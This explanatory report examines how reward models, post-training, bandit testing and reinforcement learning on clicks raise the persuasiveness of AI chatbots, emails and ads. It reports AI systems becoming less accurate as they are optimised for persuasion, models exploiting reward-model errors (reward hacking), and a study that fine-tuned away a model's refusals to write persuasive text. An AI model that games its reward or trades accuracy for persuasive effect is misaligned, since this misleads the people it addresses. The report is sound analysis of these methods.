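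In a direct comparison of the two Llama models, the 8B model with the reward model beat the 405B model without it by 1.3pp, although the larger model had about 50 times the compute. The reward model looks to be worth more than 18 times the compute here because scale helped less in this experiment. Without the reward model, the 405B model led the 8B by only 1.7pp, or about 1.0pp per tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, a gain of 2.32pp would take roughly 200 times the compute. A slope from two models is too noisy to rely on, but it shows how much the compute estimate depends on the returns to scale.

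For commercial models, the 0.63pp gain is equivalent to using 2.5 times the compute at the pooled slope, or between 1.4 and 4.6 times across the gain's interval. At the slope for models post-trained by their developers, 0.32pp per tenfold increase in compute, the same gain would be equivalent to about 90 times the compute. That figure means very little because the slope's interval includes zero and negative values. As the slope approaches zero, the equivalent compute approaches infinity, and if the slope were negative, no increase in compute would match the gain. The gain is small in percentage points, which are a safer guide here than the compute equivalent.

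None of these factors includes the compute needed to run the system. A larger model writes each reply once, while the reward-model system writes 12 drafts and runs GPT-4o on all of them. They also exclude the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, which was far more than was used to pre-train the 8B persuader.

### Would more drafts help?

An operator could generate more drafts, but the selection formula predicts that the gain would grow much more slowly than the number of drafts. The gain is proportional to E(k), which is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 3.24 for 1,000, so writing 83 times as many drafts would about double the gain on the open models, from 2.3pp to 4.6pp. On the commercial models, going from 20 drafts to 1,000 would raise the April gain from 0.8pp to 1.4pp. Reaching 10pp on the open models would take hundreds of billions of drafts per turn.

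These predictions are also optimistic because they assume the reward model ranks extreme drafts as accurately as ordinary ones. The more drafts it scores, the more likely it is that the top draft ranked first because of a scoring error.

Hackenburg and colleagues call their result "likely a lower bound" for a different reason. All the drafts in a conversation came from one randomly assigned prompt. Drafts from several prompts would have given the reward model more variety to choose from, such as one draft full of statistics and another that told a story. The prompts differed a lot in persuasiveness. In the April experiment, the information prompt was 6.3pp more persuasive than the one for deep canvassing, a technique that starts by drawing out the other person's views.

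The argument holds for an operator who doesn't know which prompt is best. But much of what such a reward model would learn is to favour the information prompt, and an operator can do that without a reward model by using that prompt every time. Choosing among prompts would add more only if different prompts suit different people or different moments in a conversation. Personalization had a small benefit (0.43pp), which suggests that differences between people wouldn't contribute much.

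Large improvements would require training the persuader itself. If training could make its average draft as good as its current best of 12, picking the best of the new drafts could raise the level again, and the gains could accumulate over several rounds. Fine-tuning the persuader on successful conversations produced no detectable gain, but those conversations were noisy examples from the first experiment. The researchers did not train it on the drafts that the reward model had picked, or use reinforcement learning to make it write replies that score highly.

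### The two versions of GPT-4o

The largest post-training difference in the study was between two versions of GPT-4o and did not come from the researchers' own training. The March 2025 version was 3.50pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version (interval 2.91 to 4.09). *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the experiments, notes that this exceeds the 3.19pp gain the study's statistical model predicts from 100 times as much compute.

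The 3.50pp figure includes conversations in which the reward model chose the replies. Without the reward model, the gap was 3.15pp (2.32 to 3.99), almost exactly what a hundredfold increase in compute is predicted to add. Because the slope is uncertain, the equivalent increase could be anywhere from 30 to 880 times.

OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the two versions, so this result does not show that human feedback matters more than scale. The new post-training may have used people's ratings, better examples, a different target for the length and style of answers, or all of these. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI measured opinion change and trained the model to produce more of it. The comparison is good evidence that post-training can matter as much as a great deal of compute, but it provides no evidence about what live persuasion feedback adds.

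If anything, the reward model looks weak by comparison. OpenAI's general post-training, which apparently wasn't aimed at persuasion, added more than 3pp to GPT-4o. The researchers' persuasion-focused reward model added 0.27pp to the August version and 0.98pp to the March version.

Part of the gap probably comes from the newer version making more checkable claims. With prompts other than the information prompt, it made 9.4 per conversation, compared with 2.9 for the older version. At 0.30pp per claim, the extra 6.5 claims would account for about 1.9pp of the 3.15pp gap. This is only a rough estimate, because the 0.30pp figure comes from comparing prompts, not versions of a model. Still, OpenAI may well have made GPT-4o more persuasive just by making it more informative.

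### The cost in accuracy

The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but less accurate. The share of their claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points (interval 1.31 to 3.13). For commercial models, where the reward model barely raised persuasion, the share fell by 1.20 points in March and 0.30 in April, and neither drop was significant. Between the two versions of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims dropped by 12.53 points.

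Fine-tuning had the opposite effect, raising accuracy by 4.89 points with no significant gain in persuasion. The fine-tuning conversations came from GPT-4o and the stronger open models, so the Llama models may have learned to respond more carefully. Larger open models were also more accurate than smaller ones with the same post-training. For open models, scale improved both persuasion and accuracy, while the reward model improved persuasion but slightly reduced accuracy.

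False claims were probably not what persuaded people. In some conversations, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive and may have been slightly less so (−0.73pp, not significant). Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

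AISI suggests that accuracy may fall because models that make more claims run out of reliable ones. That explanation fits the GPT-4o versions better than the reward model. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30pp each would explain about 0.35pp of its 2.32pp gain. But participants rated the conversations 3.3 points higher on a 100-point scale for how much they had learned. The reward model seems to have favoured replies that felt informative, only partly because they contained more factual claims.

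When an operator combines all these methods, the AI becomes more persuasive but less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, personalization and post-training it predicted would be most persuasive. Those conversations changed opinions by 15.9pp, compared with 9.4pp on average. Among people who had disagreed at the start, they changed opinions by 26.1pp. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%.

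### A test of successive training stages

A later experiment trained the persuader's weights more directly on measured opinion change. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose makers had altered it to refuse less. The training had three stages. Because the model still refused to write persuasively, the researchers first fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories to remove the remaining refusals. They then fine-tuned it on claims paired with persuasive arguments, from a dataset Anthropic published in 2024.

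For the last stage, they used the opinion changes Anthropic had recorded for those arguments. They paired arguments for the same claim whose measured effects differed by more than two rating points, and trained the model to prefer the more effective one in each pair. This method, preference optimization, adjusts a model directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

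The researchers randomly assigned 835 American adults to five groups. Each person gave an opinion on ten issues, such as enlarging the Supreme Court or keeping the penny, read a text about each, and gave their opinion again. The control group read one neutral sentence stating the position. The other four groups read texts tailored to each person's profile, written by GPT-4 or by the model at one of its three stages.

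| Text | People | Average opinion change (study's own scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| After conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| After persuasive fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 |
| After preference optimization | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning raised opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations over conspiracy training. This stage used the arguments without selecting those that had moved people most, and it mostly made a model trained on conspiracy blogs more competent at writing arguments. The Llama models in the Levers experiments could already hold a persuasive conversation, so they had less of this competence to gain. That helps explain why fine-tuning failed there, although the reward model worked. Preference optimization, the stage here that did use measured opinion change, added only another 0.03, which is not significant.

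However, this null result is only weak evidence that preference optimization adds nothing. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for its effect runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, so it could still add nearly as much as fine-tuning did. Dalmiere and colleagues also note that both stages drew on the same collection of arguments, which may have left little new to learn in the last stage.

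Another reason for caution is that GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than the neutral sentence, whereas static messages by GPT-4o had an effect of about 6pp in the Levers experiments. Either the prompt for GPT-4 was poor or the study's measure was not very sensitive. The study was also not preregistered, and the effect of training depended on people's initial opinions in a way that violated the assumptions of the planned analysis.

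### One round of learning

Both experiments used one round of training on human reactions. Dalmiere and colleagues used records about two years old. Hackenburg and colleagues collected their own and tested the resulting system in new conversations, completing only one cycle of a closed loop.

The researchers could have retrained the reward model on the March experiment, which produced about 26,000 new persuasive conversations. The reward model had chosen the replies in about 12,000 of them, and these would have been the most useful for retraining because they included replies it overrated as well as replies it rated correctly. But the April experiment began a week after the March one ended, and its reward model was still based on conversations from the first experiment. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) repeated the cycle many times with simulated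 listeners and found that belief change and fabricated claims both increased.

The Levers experiments were designed to compare many methods at once. A single round was enough for that, but not to estimate how far a persuader would improve with repeated retraining on reactions to its latest replies. After a second round with real people, the corrected reward model might have added another 2pp to the open models, or the first round might already have captured most of what selection can add.

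## What do advertisers and campaigns gain by testing many messages on real people?

Hackenburg and colleagues paid tens of thousands of participants for one round of feedback. Advertisers and publishers get feedback in the normal course of business, by seeing whether people open an email or a headline. They have compared messages this way for years and on far larger audiences, so their results give a good idea of how much choosing among tested messages can add when live human responses cost little.

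The standard method is a fixed split test, or A/B test. The operator shows several messages to equal, randomly chosen groups, then sends the winner to everyone else. The news site Upworthy chose its headlines this way from 2013 to 2015. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) analysed 17,681 of Upworthy's tests, which compared 4.4 headlines on average and gave each about 3,600 views. In one test, a headline that cast Yoko Ono as New York's only defence against fracking drew 34 clicks from 2,734 views, while a plainer one about the state's water supply drew 15 from 2,675.

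Picking the right headline can double a story's readership. But a split test shows the worst headline as often as the best until it ends, and news goes stale within a day or two. By the time editors know which headline is best, much of the audience may have seen a worse one.

### How Thompson sampling shifts traffic

A bandit reduces this waste by moving traffic during the test. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is one of the most widely used methods. For each message it keeps a probability distribution over the message's true success rate, which narrows as results arrive. With yes-or-no reactions such as clicks, this can be a beta distribution, a curve over rates from 0 to 1 with two parameters. The version in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) works like this:

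1. Give every message a starting distribution. If both parameters are 1, all success rates are equally likely.
2. Draw one random rate from each message's distribution.
3. Show the next person the message with the highest draw.
4. If the person clicks, add 1 to that message's first parameter. Otherwise, add 1 to its second.
5. Go back to step 2.

A message with a mediocre record can still produce the highest draw if few people have seen it. Over many draws, each message's share of the traffic equals the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best. An operator who sends emails in batches can calculate these probabilities after each batch and split the next batch in those proportions.

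Suppose a company has three messages and sends each batch to 3,000 people. It splits the first batch equally and uses Thompson sampling from then on. (The shares are rounded.)

| Message | Clicks in batch 1 | Estimated rate | Share of batch 2 | Clicks in batch 2 | Estimated rate | Share of batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 1,000 | 5.1% | 16% | 30 of 480 | 5.5% | 57% |
| B | 60 of 1,000 | 6.1% | 83% | 125 of 2,490 | 5.3% | 41% |
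| C | 40 of 1,000 | 4.1% | 1% | 1 of 30 | 4.1% | 1% |

Message B's early lead was partly luck. After 2,490 more people had seen it, its estimated click rate fell below A's, and most of the third batch went to A. A simpler rule that always sends the current leader would have given B the whole second batch. If people had kept clicking on B at the same 5.0% rate, B would still have led A by 5.3% to 5.1%, and the company would have kept sending the wrong message.

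### Finding the best message and losing less on the way

An operator may want a test to find the best message and to lose few clicks along the way. Regret measures that loss by adding up, for everyone in the test, how much worse their message was than the best one available. Thompson sampling is very good at keeping regret low but less good at identifying the best message, and *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) calls it sub-optimal for that purpose. Once one message leads, the method shows its closest rival to too few people to settle which is better.

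*Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) introduced a small change that fixes this, called top-two Thompson sampling. The algorithm draws a leader as before but shows it only half the time. The other half, it repeats the draw until a different message wins and shows that one. In the example above, 50% of the second batch would have seen B, 47% A and 3% C. Message A would have had about 1,400 people instead of 480, but the test would have produced fewer clicks if B had really been the best. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) recommends the same change when the length of the test matters.

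Even so, a bandit can be better than an equal split at finding the winner because it stops showing people messages that are clearly bad. In *Adaptive Experimental Design*, Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green cite a growing statistical literature on this advantage and apply it to political science. The advantage should be largest when an operator has many weak candidates and a small audience.

Sending more people the leading message during a test can also distort the results. If response rates are rising, perhaps because later emails go out at a better hour, that message gets more of its results from the better period and looks more effective than it is. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a guide from a network of political scientists, suggests splitting some people equally among the messages throughout the test, which allows an unbiased comparison.

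### Bandits on existing ads and headlines

The gains from bandits are modest when the messages already exist. *Customer Acquisition via Display Advertising Using Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments* (Schwartz, Bradlow and Fader, 2017) describes a 2012 experiment for a large American bank with four banner designs in three sizes. The researchers randomly assigned each ad impression either to Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm they updated roughly weekly, or to an equal split. Over 62 days and more than 750 million impressions, the bandit brought in 8% more customers than the equal split. In simulations, optimizing for clicks instead of completed applications would have brought in about 10% fewer customers, a loss about as large as the bandit's gain.

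Ye and colleagues asked whether a language model could replace live headline tests. On held-out Upworthy tests, random guessing would pick the winner 33% of the time. GPT-3.5 did no better, and GPT-4 reached 38% to 40%. Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the results of 12,376 earlier tests, and it picked the winner 46.9% of the time. On this task, training on human reactions raised accuracy more than moving from a small model to a far larger one. With another prediction method, though, increasing the training data from 20% to 70% of the archive raised accuracy only from 44% to 46%. Newer models may predict better than GPT-4 did.

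Their combined method, LOLA, uses the model's predictions as starting estimates for a bandit. It treats a predicted click rate of 1% as if, say, 1,000 people had already seen the headline and 10 had clicked. Real clicks then correct the prediction. In simulations on the Upworthy data, LOLA earned 8% to 9% more clicks than a split test when there was little traffic, and 4% to 5% more when there was plenty.

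Few large advertisers seem to take advantage of this. In *Experimentation and Performance in Advertising*, Runge, Geinitz and Ejdemyr, who all worked at Facebook, studied thousands of large advertisers on the platform and found that only a minority ran experiments. Those that did got more purchases for their money, but this may be because well-run companies are both more likely to experiment and better at advertising.

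### Meta's field study

The bank and Upworthy could do no better than their best existing message. In July 2026, Meta researchers published results from a system that also writes new messages, in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026). They first trained a ranker, a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, on the advertiser's past experiments to predict which of two messages would do better. The ranker learned from comparisons within each experiment because open rates in different campaigns aren't comparable.

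An ordinary language model then wrote five variants of a human-written email, and the ranker put them in order. The language model read the ordered list, described why the top ones seemed better, and wrote five more. The ranker scored all ten, and the best went to human reviewers. The researchers ran this process many times in parallel. They did not change the language model's weights, unlike the Meta team, which trained its ad-writing model, AdLlama, on click data.

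The main test compared 10 human-written emails with 40 AI-refined ones on 5.1 million recipients in three batches. The first batch was an equal split, and Thompson sampling divided the other two. The six emails with the highest open rates were all AI-refined. Two more campaigns had similar results:

| Campaign | Audience | Human messages | AI-refined messages | Best AI message over best human one |
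|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional email | 5.1 million | 10 | 40 | +45.1% |
| Push notification | 2.7 million | 3 | 10 | +46.7% |
| Second promotional email | 2.1 million | 7 | 25 | +36.2% |

Luck explains very little of these leads. If the main test's batches were of equal size, about 34,000 people received each email in the first batch alone. With an open rate of 20%, the standard error would be about 1% of that rate, and picking the highest of 50 results would exaggerate the winner's open rate by only 2% or 3%.

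The ranker ordered the final emails poorly. The email it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, below the average human email, and the winning email was 19th in its ranking. None of the six emails that beat the best human one was in its top ten, although five were in its top 30. Lee and colleagues present the top-30 result as evidence that the ranker is useful for building a list of candidates, if not for choosing the winner. But a random ordering would also place at least five of the six in the top 30 about 22% of the time. This was a hard test, because the ranker had already chosen most of these emails from groups of ten, and the weaker drafts never reached the public.

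A check without live recipients gives better evidence for the ranker. Lee and colleagues trained a second ranker on separate experiments and had it score the drafts. The average score implied that a new draft would beat a first draft about 59% of the time after one round of refinement, but only 54% after three. The first ranker only approximates human reactions, and the later rounds seem to have exploited its errors. Meta therefore stopped at one round. More rounds would presumably require a ranker trained on fresh human reactions to the new kinds of message.

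The bandit method, Thompson sampling, barely affected which email won. Lee and colleagues simulated a test on 100,000 people with the 10 human emails and the ranker's 30 favourite AI-refined ones, treating the observed open rates as the true ones. Thompson sampling and an equal split both found an email better than the best human one in practically every run. But Thompson sampling cut the regret per recipient from 0.442 to 0.156 of the average human email's open rate. If that rate were 20%, this would mean about 5,700 extra opens during the test. When the simulation included only the ranker's ten favourites, neither method could improve on the best human email because none of the ten beat it.

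### Where the 45% came from

The ranking in the main test is weak evidence that the AI wrote better emails. AI-refined emails made up 80% of those tested and took 8 of the top 10 places, which matches their share. If chance alone had decided the order, the top six would all have been AI-refined about 24% of the time.

The typical AI email was no better than the average human one. Of the 50 emails, 22 beat the human average, and humans wrote at least two of those, so at most half of the AI emails beat it.

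The size of the lead is harder to attribute to the number of emails, because the human emails hardly differed from one another. Thompson sampling's regret of 0.156 was 66% lower than the regret from always sending the best human email, which must therefore have been about 0.46. Given the 45.1% lead, the best human email was then only about 2% better than the average human one. In a bell curve, the best of 40 messages is expected to be 2.16 standard deviations above average and the best of 10 to be 1.54 above, so quadrupling the candidates adds about 0.6 standard deviations. With so little variation, writing 40 human emails instead of 10 would have improved the best one by less than 1%.

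Nearly all of the lead must therefore have come from the wider spread in the AI emails' performance. A few were far better than anything the human writers produced, and many were worse. The language model was prompted to vary its angles, tones, hooks and structures, whereas the human writers may have kept to a house style. Writers who experimented more might have narrowed the gap.

The same figures give a rough idea of what the live test contributed. Relative to the average human email:

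- testing the ten human emails and sending the best would have raised opens by about 2%
- sending a random one of the ranker's 30 favourite AI emails, without a test, would have raised them by about 5%
- testing the AI emails and sending the best raised them by about 48%

Varied messages and live human responses each helped little without the other. Closed-loop optimization did much better here than the reward model's 0.63pp on commercial chatbots, perhaps because the emails varied more than those chatbots' replies.

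The test did not include AI emails written without the ranker, so it can't show how much the ranker contributed. Lee and colleagues also did not vary the size of the language model, which rules out comparing the gain with that from scale. A larger model might have written more strong emails, or just more consistent ones.

Opening an email is also weak evidence of a changed belief. People decide whether to open an email before they read it, so the test mainly selects for subject lines that make them curious. Lee and colleagues did not report purchases, which are rarer and take longer to happen. An email opened 45% more often may sell no more than the others if the extra readers aren't interested in the product.

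### Political ads

Campaign tests come closer to measuring persuasion because they ask people how they would vote. Hewitt and colleagues analysed an archive of 617 video ads from 51 American campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, which the company Swayable had tested on about 500,000 people. They had every such test that Swayable ran during the period studied, so the results aren't skewed by campaigns hiding their failures.

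The average test compared about four ads. The last column of the table gives the selection formula's result for a test of that size, assuming individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points.

| Election | Average effect on vote choice | Spread of true effects | People per ad | Expected gain from picking the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27pp | 1.42pp | 479 | 1.05pp |
| 2020, down-ballot | 1.18pp | 0.47pp | 348 | 0.14pp |
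| 2020, presidential | 0.85pp | 0.34pp | 717 | 0.10pp |

The winning ad from a typical test would have been almost 50% more effective than an average ad in 2018, but only about 12% more effective in 2020. A campaign that adjusted the 2020 answers for party and ideology, as Hewitt and colleagues could, would have less noise and might gain about 0.2 percentage points. The down-ballot spread is uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 0.85 percentage points.

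These gains are much smaller than the 1.59pp that a tenfold increase in compute added in the conversation experiments. The comparison isn't fair, since people change their vote less easily than their opinion about a policy they have rarely considered. But it shows that testing messages on people does not guarantee a large improvement. When professionals have made all the ads and most voters already know the candidates, there is little difference between the messages for a test to find.

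Hewitt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that campaigns should test more. They simulated a Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to produce an ad and $2.50 per test participant, and wins one vote per $200 of untested advertising. The best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on producing and testing alternatives. With $1 million, this strategy won 1,581 votes on top of the 5,000 that untested ads would have won, a gain of 32%. With $5 million, it won 15,197 on top of 25,000, a gain of 61%. Testing helps rich campaigns most because they can afford better tests and show the best ad to more people.

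The campaign has to find an ad about 80% better than average to get 61% more votes after spending about an eighth of its money on testing. That takes a far larger test than the ones in the archive. The simulation also assumes that the spread between ads is 51% of their average effect, which is the average across elections and outcomes. For vote choice in 2020, the spread was 40%.

The most important assumption is that the ad that does best in a survey also does best on television. Effects are much smaller outside the survey. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* divides survey effects by about 100 in its simulations, so an effect of 1.5pp in a survey becomes 0.015pp in the field. If every ad's effect shrinks in the same proportion, the ranking stays the same. But some ads may wear off faster than others, and Hewitt and colleagues know of no direct test of the assumption.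 Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells these experiments.

In the simulation, 20 videos at $15,000 each cost $300,000. A language model can write thousands of text messages for almost nothing, so a campaign using one could spend nearly all its testing money on participants. If AI-written political messages varied as much in effectiveness as Meta's emails did, campaigns could gain far more from testing than they did in 2020, but nobody in these studies measured that variation.

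### Why campaigns can't just pick the winner themselves

The selection formula measures gains against a randomly chosen message, so a campaign that can already judge which messages persuade would gain less from testing than the formula suggests. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) checked whether campaign professionals have this judgement.

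Researchers collected 172 written messages on 21 issues, such as legalizing marijuana and cancelling student debt, from sources like voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. To measure the messages' effects, they randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three of the issues or to a control group that read none. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages had worked. Of the practitioners, 91% were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

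Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance. The public expected messages to have larger effects than they did, but once Broockman and colleagues accounted for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Experience and expertise on an issue didn't help. Each message had fewer than 400 observations, so the measured effects are noisy, and even a perfect judge would have disagreed with some of them. Still, a randomly chosen message looks like a reasonable stand-in for what a campaign would run without testing.

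Headlines are hard to judge too. When Ye and colleagues asked survey participants to pick the catchier of two Upworthy headlines whose click rates differed significantly, the participants did no better than guessing.

Hewitt and colleagues found few general rules that a campaign could learn from its tests and apply to new ads. They had research assistants code each ad for its tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts and other features. In 39 comparisons across elections, the only consistent pattern was that pushier ads did more to improve a candidate's favourability in both the presidential and down-ballot races of 2020. The pattern did not hold for vote choice. Together, the main features explained 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice in 2018, 39% in the 2020 down-ballot races, and none in the 2020 presidential race.

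Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed several studies that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart. The ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time too, so a campaign can keep running a winning ad for months. But what it learns about why the ad won may be useless at the next election.

This is also a problem for a reward model. A language model may find subtler patterns than research assistants can code, but if the patterns change, a reward model trained on one election's tests will favour the wrong messages in the next. An operator with a live audience can correct the reward model with new reactions, which neither a larger archive nor a larger model can supply.

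## What happens when clicks and user retention train the model itself?

The language model in Meta's email test stayed the same, but another team at the company used clicks to train its model. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites Facebook ad text. The team tested it in early 2024 and published the results in July 2025.

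AdLlama works inside a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. Up to five versions then run, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that do best. The tool's first model, from November 2023, was trained only to imitate examples of well-rewritten ads.

### How clicks became a reward

Whether someone clicks on an ad depends on the picture, the product and the audience as well as the text. To isolate the text, Jiang and colleagues used old ads that advertisers had run with several different texts while keeping everything else the same. In each pair of texts for the same ad, the one with the higher click rate counted as preferred. The team collected about 7 million such pairs, and each text had at least 2,000 views.

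They trained a reward model on these pairs. It gives each text a score r, and the probability that text 1 beats text 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two scores in a pair matters, as with the ranker in the email test. The team also tried predicting click rates directly, but that version was worse at ranking similar texts.

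On new pairs of texts, the reward model picked the one with the higher click rate about 57% of the time. If click rates follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.22 between its scores and the measured rates. Some of its apparent mistakes were due to chance variation in the measured rates. For a text with 2,000 views and a click rate of 3%, the standard error is about an eighth of the rate, so the worse text in a pair will sometimes have the higher measured rate.

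In the last stage, the language model rewrote human-written ads and learned from the reward model's scores through reinforcement learning. The algorithm maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − α × length(y)

where x is the original text and y is the rewrite.

- **r(x, y)** is the reward model's score, which stands in for clicks.
- **KL(π, π_ref)** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, normally the one it started from. It is zero if nothing has changed. The weight β sets the price of drifting, which keeps the text fluent and close to the kind of text the reward model can judge.
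- **length(y)** is the number of tokens in the rewrite, and α sets the price of each one. Without this term, the ads tended to become too long.

The penalties weren't enough. After a certain point in training, the reward kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, because the model had started to exploit the reward model's errors. The team therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human ratings to choose an earlier version of the ad-writing model.

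### The Facebook test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly assigned either AdLlama or an improved imitation model in the tool. Both models started from the same 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Jiang and colleagues compared click rates across all the ads each advertiser created to prompt an action such as a purchase or a sign-up.

AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand views. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate. The 6.7% estimate adjusts for each advertiser's past click rate and other traits. Without adjustment, the AdLlama group's click rate was 13% higher (3.44% against 3.04%).

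The result doesn't isolate how persuasive AdLlama's text was. Advertisers could ignore its suggestions, which would dilute the effect. But advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, though no more ads. That gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from, which could have raised clicks even if the average text was no better.

Both models were the same size, so the test gives a clean estimate of what reinforcement learning adds at a fixed scale. But no group of advertisers had a larger model, so the test can't show how much larger a model would have to be to match the gain. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as a single round of offline learning. All the training data came from old ads written by people, and the clicks on AdLlama's own texts never went back into the model. They suggest feeding those results back as a next step. They rewarded clicks rather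 than purchases because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

### Training on predicted purchases

The Chinese search company Baidu trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write search ads (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *RELATE*). It rewarded the model for increasing the predicted share of views that lead to both a click and a conversion, such as a purchase, and penalized overused phrases, factual errors, irrelevance and risky claims.

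In live traffic, the new system raised this conversion rate by 9.19% over Baidu's old ad-writing model. An ordinary fine-tuned version of the same 8-billion-parameter model raised it by 5.25%, so reinforcement learning and the new rewards added about 3.7% (1.0919/1.0525). The paper gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals for these tests, so the 3.7% could be partly noise.

Wang and colleagues also added the rewards one at a time and recorded the results at the same point in training:

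| Rewards used | Predicted conversion rate | Diversity score | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Plus diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Full system | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

When the team added conversions to the reward, the predicted conversion rate more than tripled, but the ads became repetitive and less accurate or relevant. Later rewards fixed the text but cut the predicted rate by more than half. An operator who didn't care about quality might therefore get more from this method than Baidu did. These rates are only predictions, though, and real people might not have bought more from the repetitive ads.

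### What repetition adds

Neither company measured the effect of repeating the training loop. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, did so with a system that updates every day. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that suggests search queries on Taobao's home page. The model predicts what a shopper may want to look for and does not argue for anything, so it is a test of repeated learning and provides little evidence about persuasion.

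Each day, Taobao retrains its click-prediction model on the latest user logs. The language model then gets another round of reinforcement learning, with those predictions as part of its reward. In a ten-day live test, the version with daily updates consistently had a higher click rate than the one without. Xu and colleagues show the difference in a graph but don't state its size. The paper's larger gains, such as 10.31% more orders over thirty days, were measured for the whole new system, so they can't be credited to daily updating.

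Even a clear benefit from daily updates could mean either that the model improves with each round or that it is only keeping up with shoppers whose interests change from week to week. In the second case, the updates would prevent a decline without making the system stronger over time.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of updates to Meta's chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which play characters that users create. It covers 15 successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. For each release, the researchers compared users of the new version with users of the current one for seven days. They measured breadth (how regularly people used the chatbots) and depth (the amount of use among people who used them at all).

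Seven of the eight releases raised both breadth and depth, with best results of 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The exception was version 12, which left breadth unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's 71% of the time on real users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 44% of the time on internal ones. The training had pushed too far towards replies that the reward model scored highly. The team now aims for about 60%, which limits each round to a small change.

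Nie and colleagues also tested whether fresh data helps by training the same starting model on conversations from either the latest version or earlier ones. Fresh conversations raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. This is the best evidence here that collecting new conversations with live users is more useful than reusing old ones.

Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 did no better than chance at predicting which replies people would prefer in October's live chats (50.3%). Once the team added October's data, accuracy on those chats rose to 64.4%.

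But these reward models learned mostly from paid annotators' preferences. The team found users' own signals, such as a thumbs-up, too easy to exploit as a direct reward, partly because people often give a thumbs-up to a friendly goodbye. Users supplied the conversations and helped select some training examples, and the team used their behavior in live tests to judge whether a version had worked. Some of the gains also came from new features. Breadth rose by 1.7% when the chatbots began to create pictures on request, with no change in how they argued or chatted.

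### Feedback and scale together

Large platforms can combine the two routes. Meta says its Adaptive Ranking Model, which selects the ad each person sees, has about a trillion parameters. It learns from long records of users' behaviour. Since its launch on Instagram in late 2025, it has raised conversions by 3% and click rates by 5% among the users it serves.

The older ranking systems already learned from user behaviour, so these figures are closer to the benefit of adding scale to a feedback system than to the benefit of feedback. They also include the effects of changes in the model's design and in how much of each person's history it can use. Meta plans to make the model learn almost instantly from new behaviour but has not yet done so. Since the model only picks among existing ads, it can match people with products they already want without making any ad more convincing.

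In a rough offline comparison, Xu and colleagues tested their 30-billion-parameter model for Taobao against two larger models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had no training on Taobao's data. When each model suggested 30 queries, theirs matched users' actual queries 7.45% of the time, compared with 0.21% for GPT-5.1 and 0.17% for Gemini. It found the right product category 47% of the time, compared with about 34% for each of the other two.

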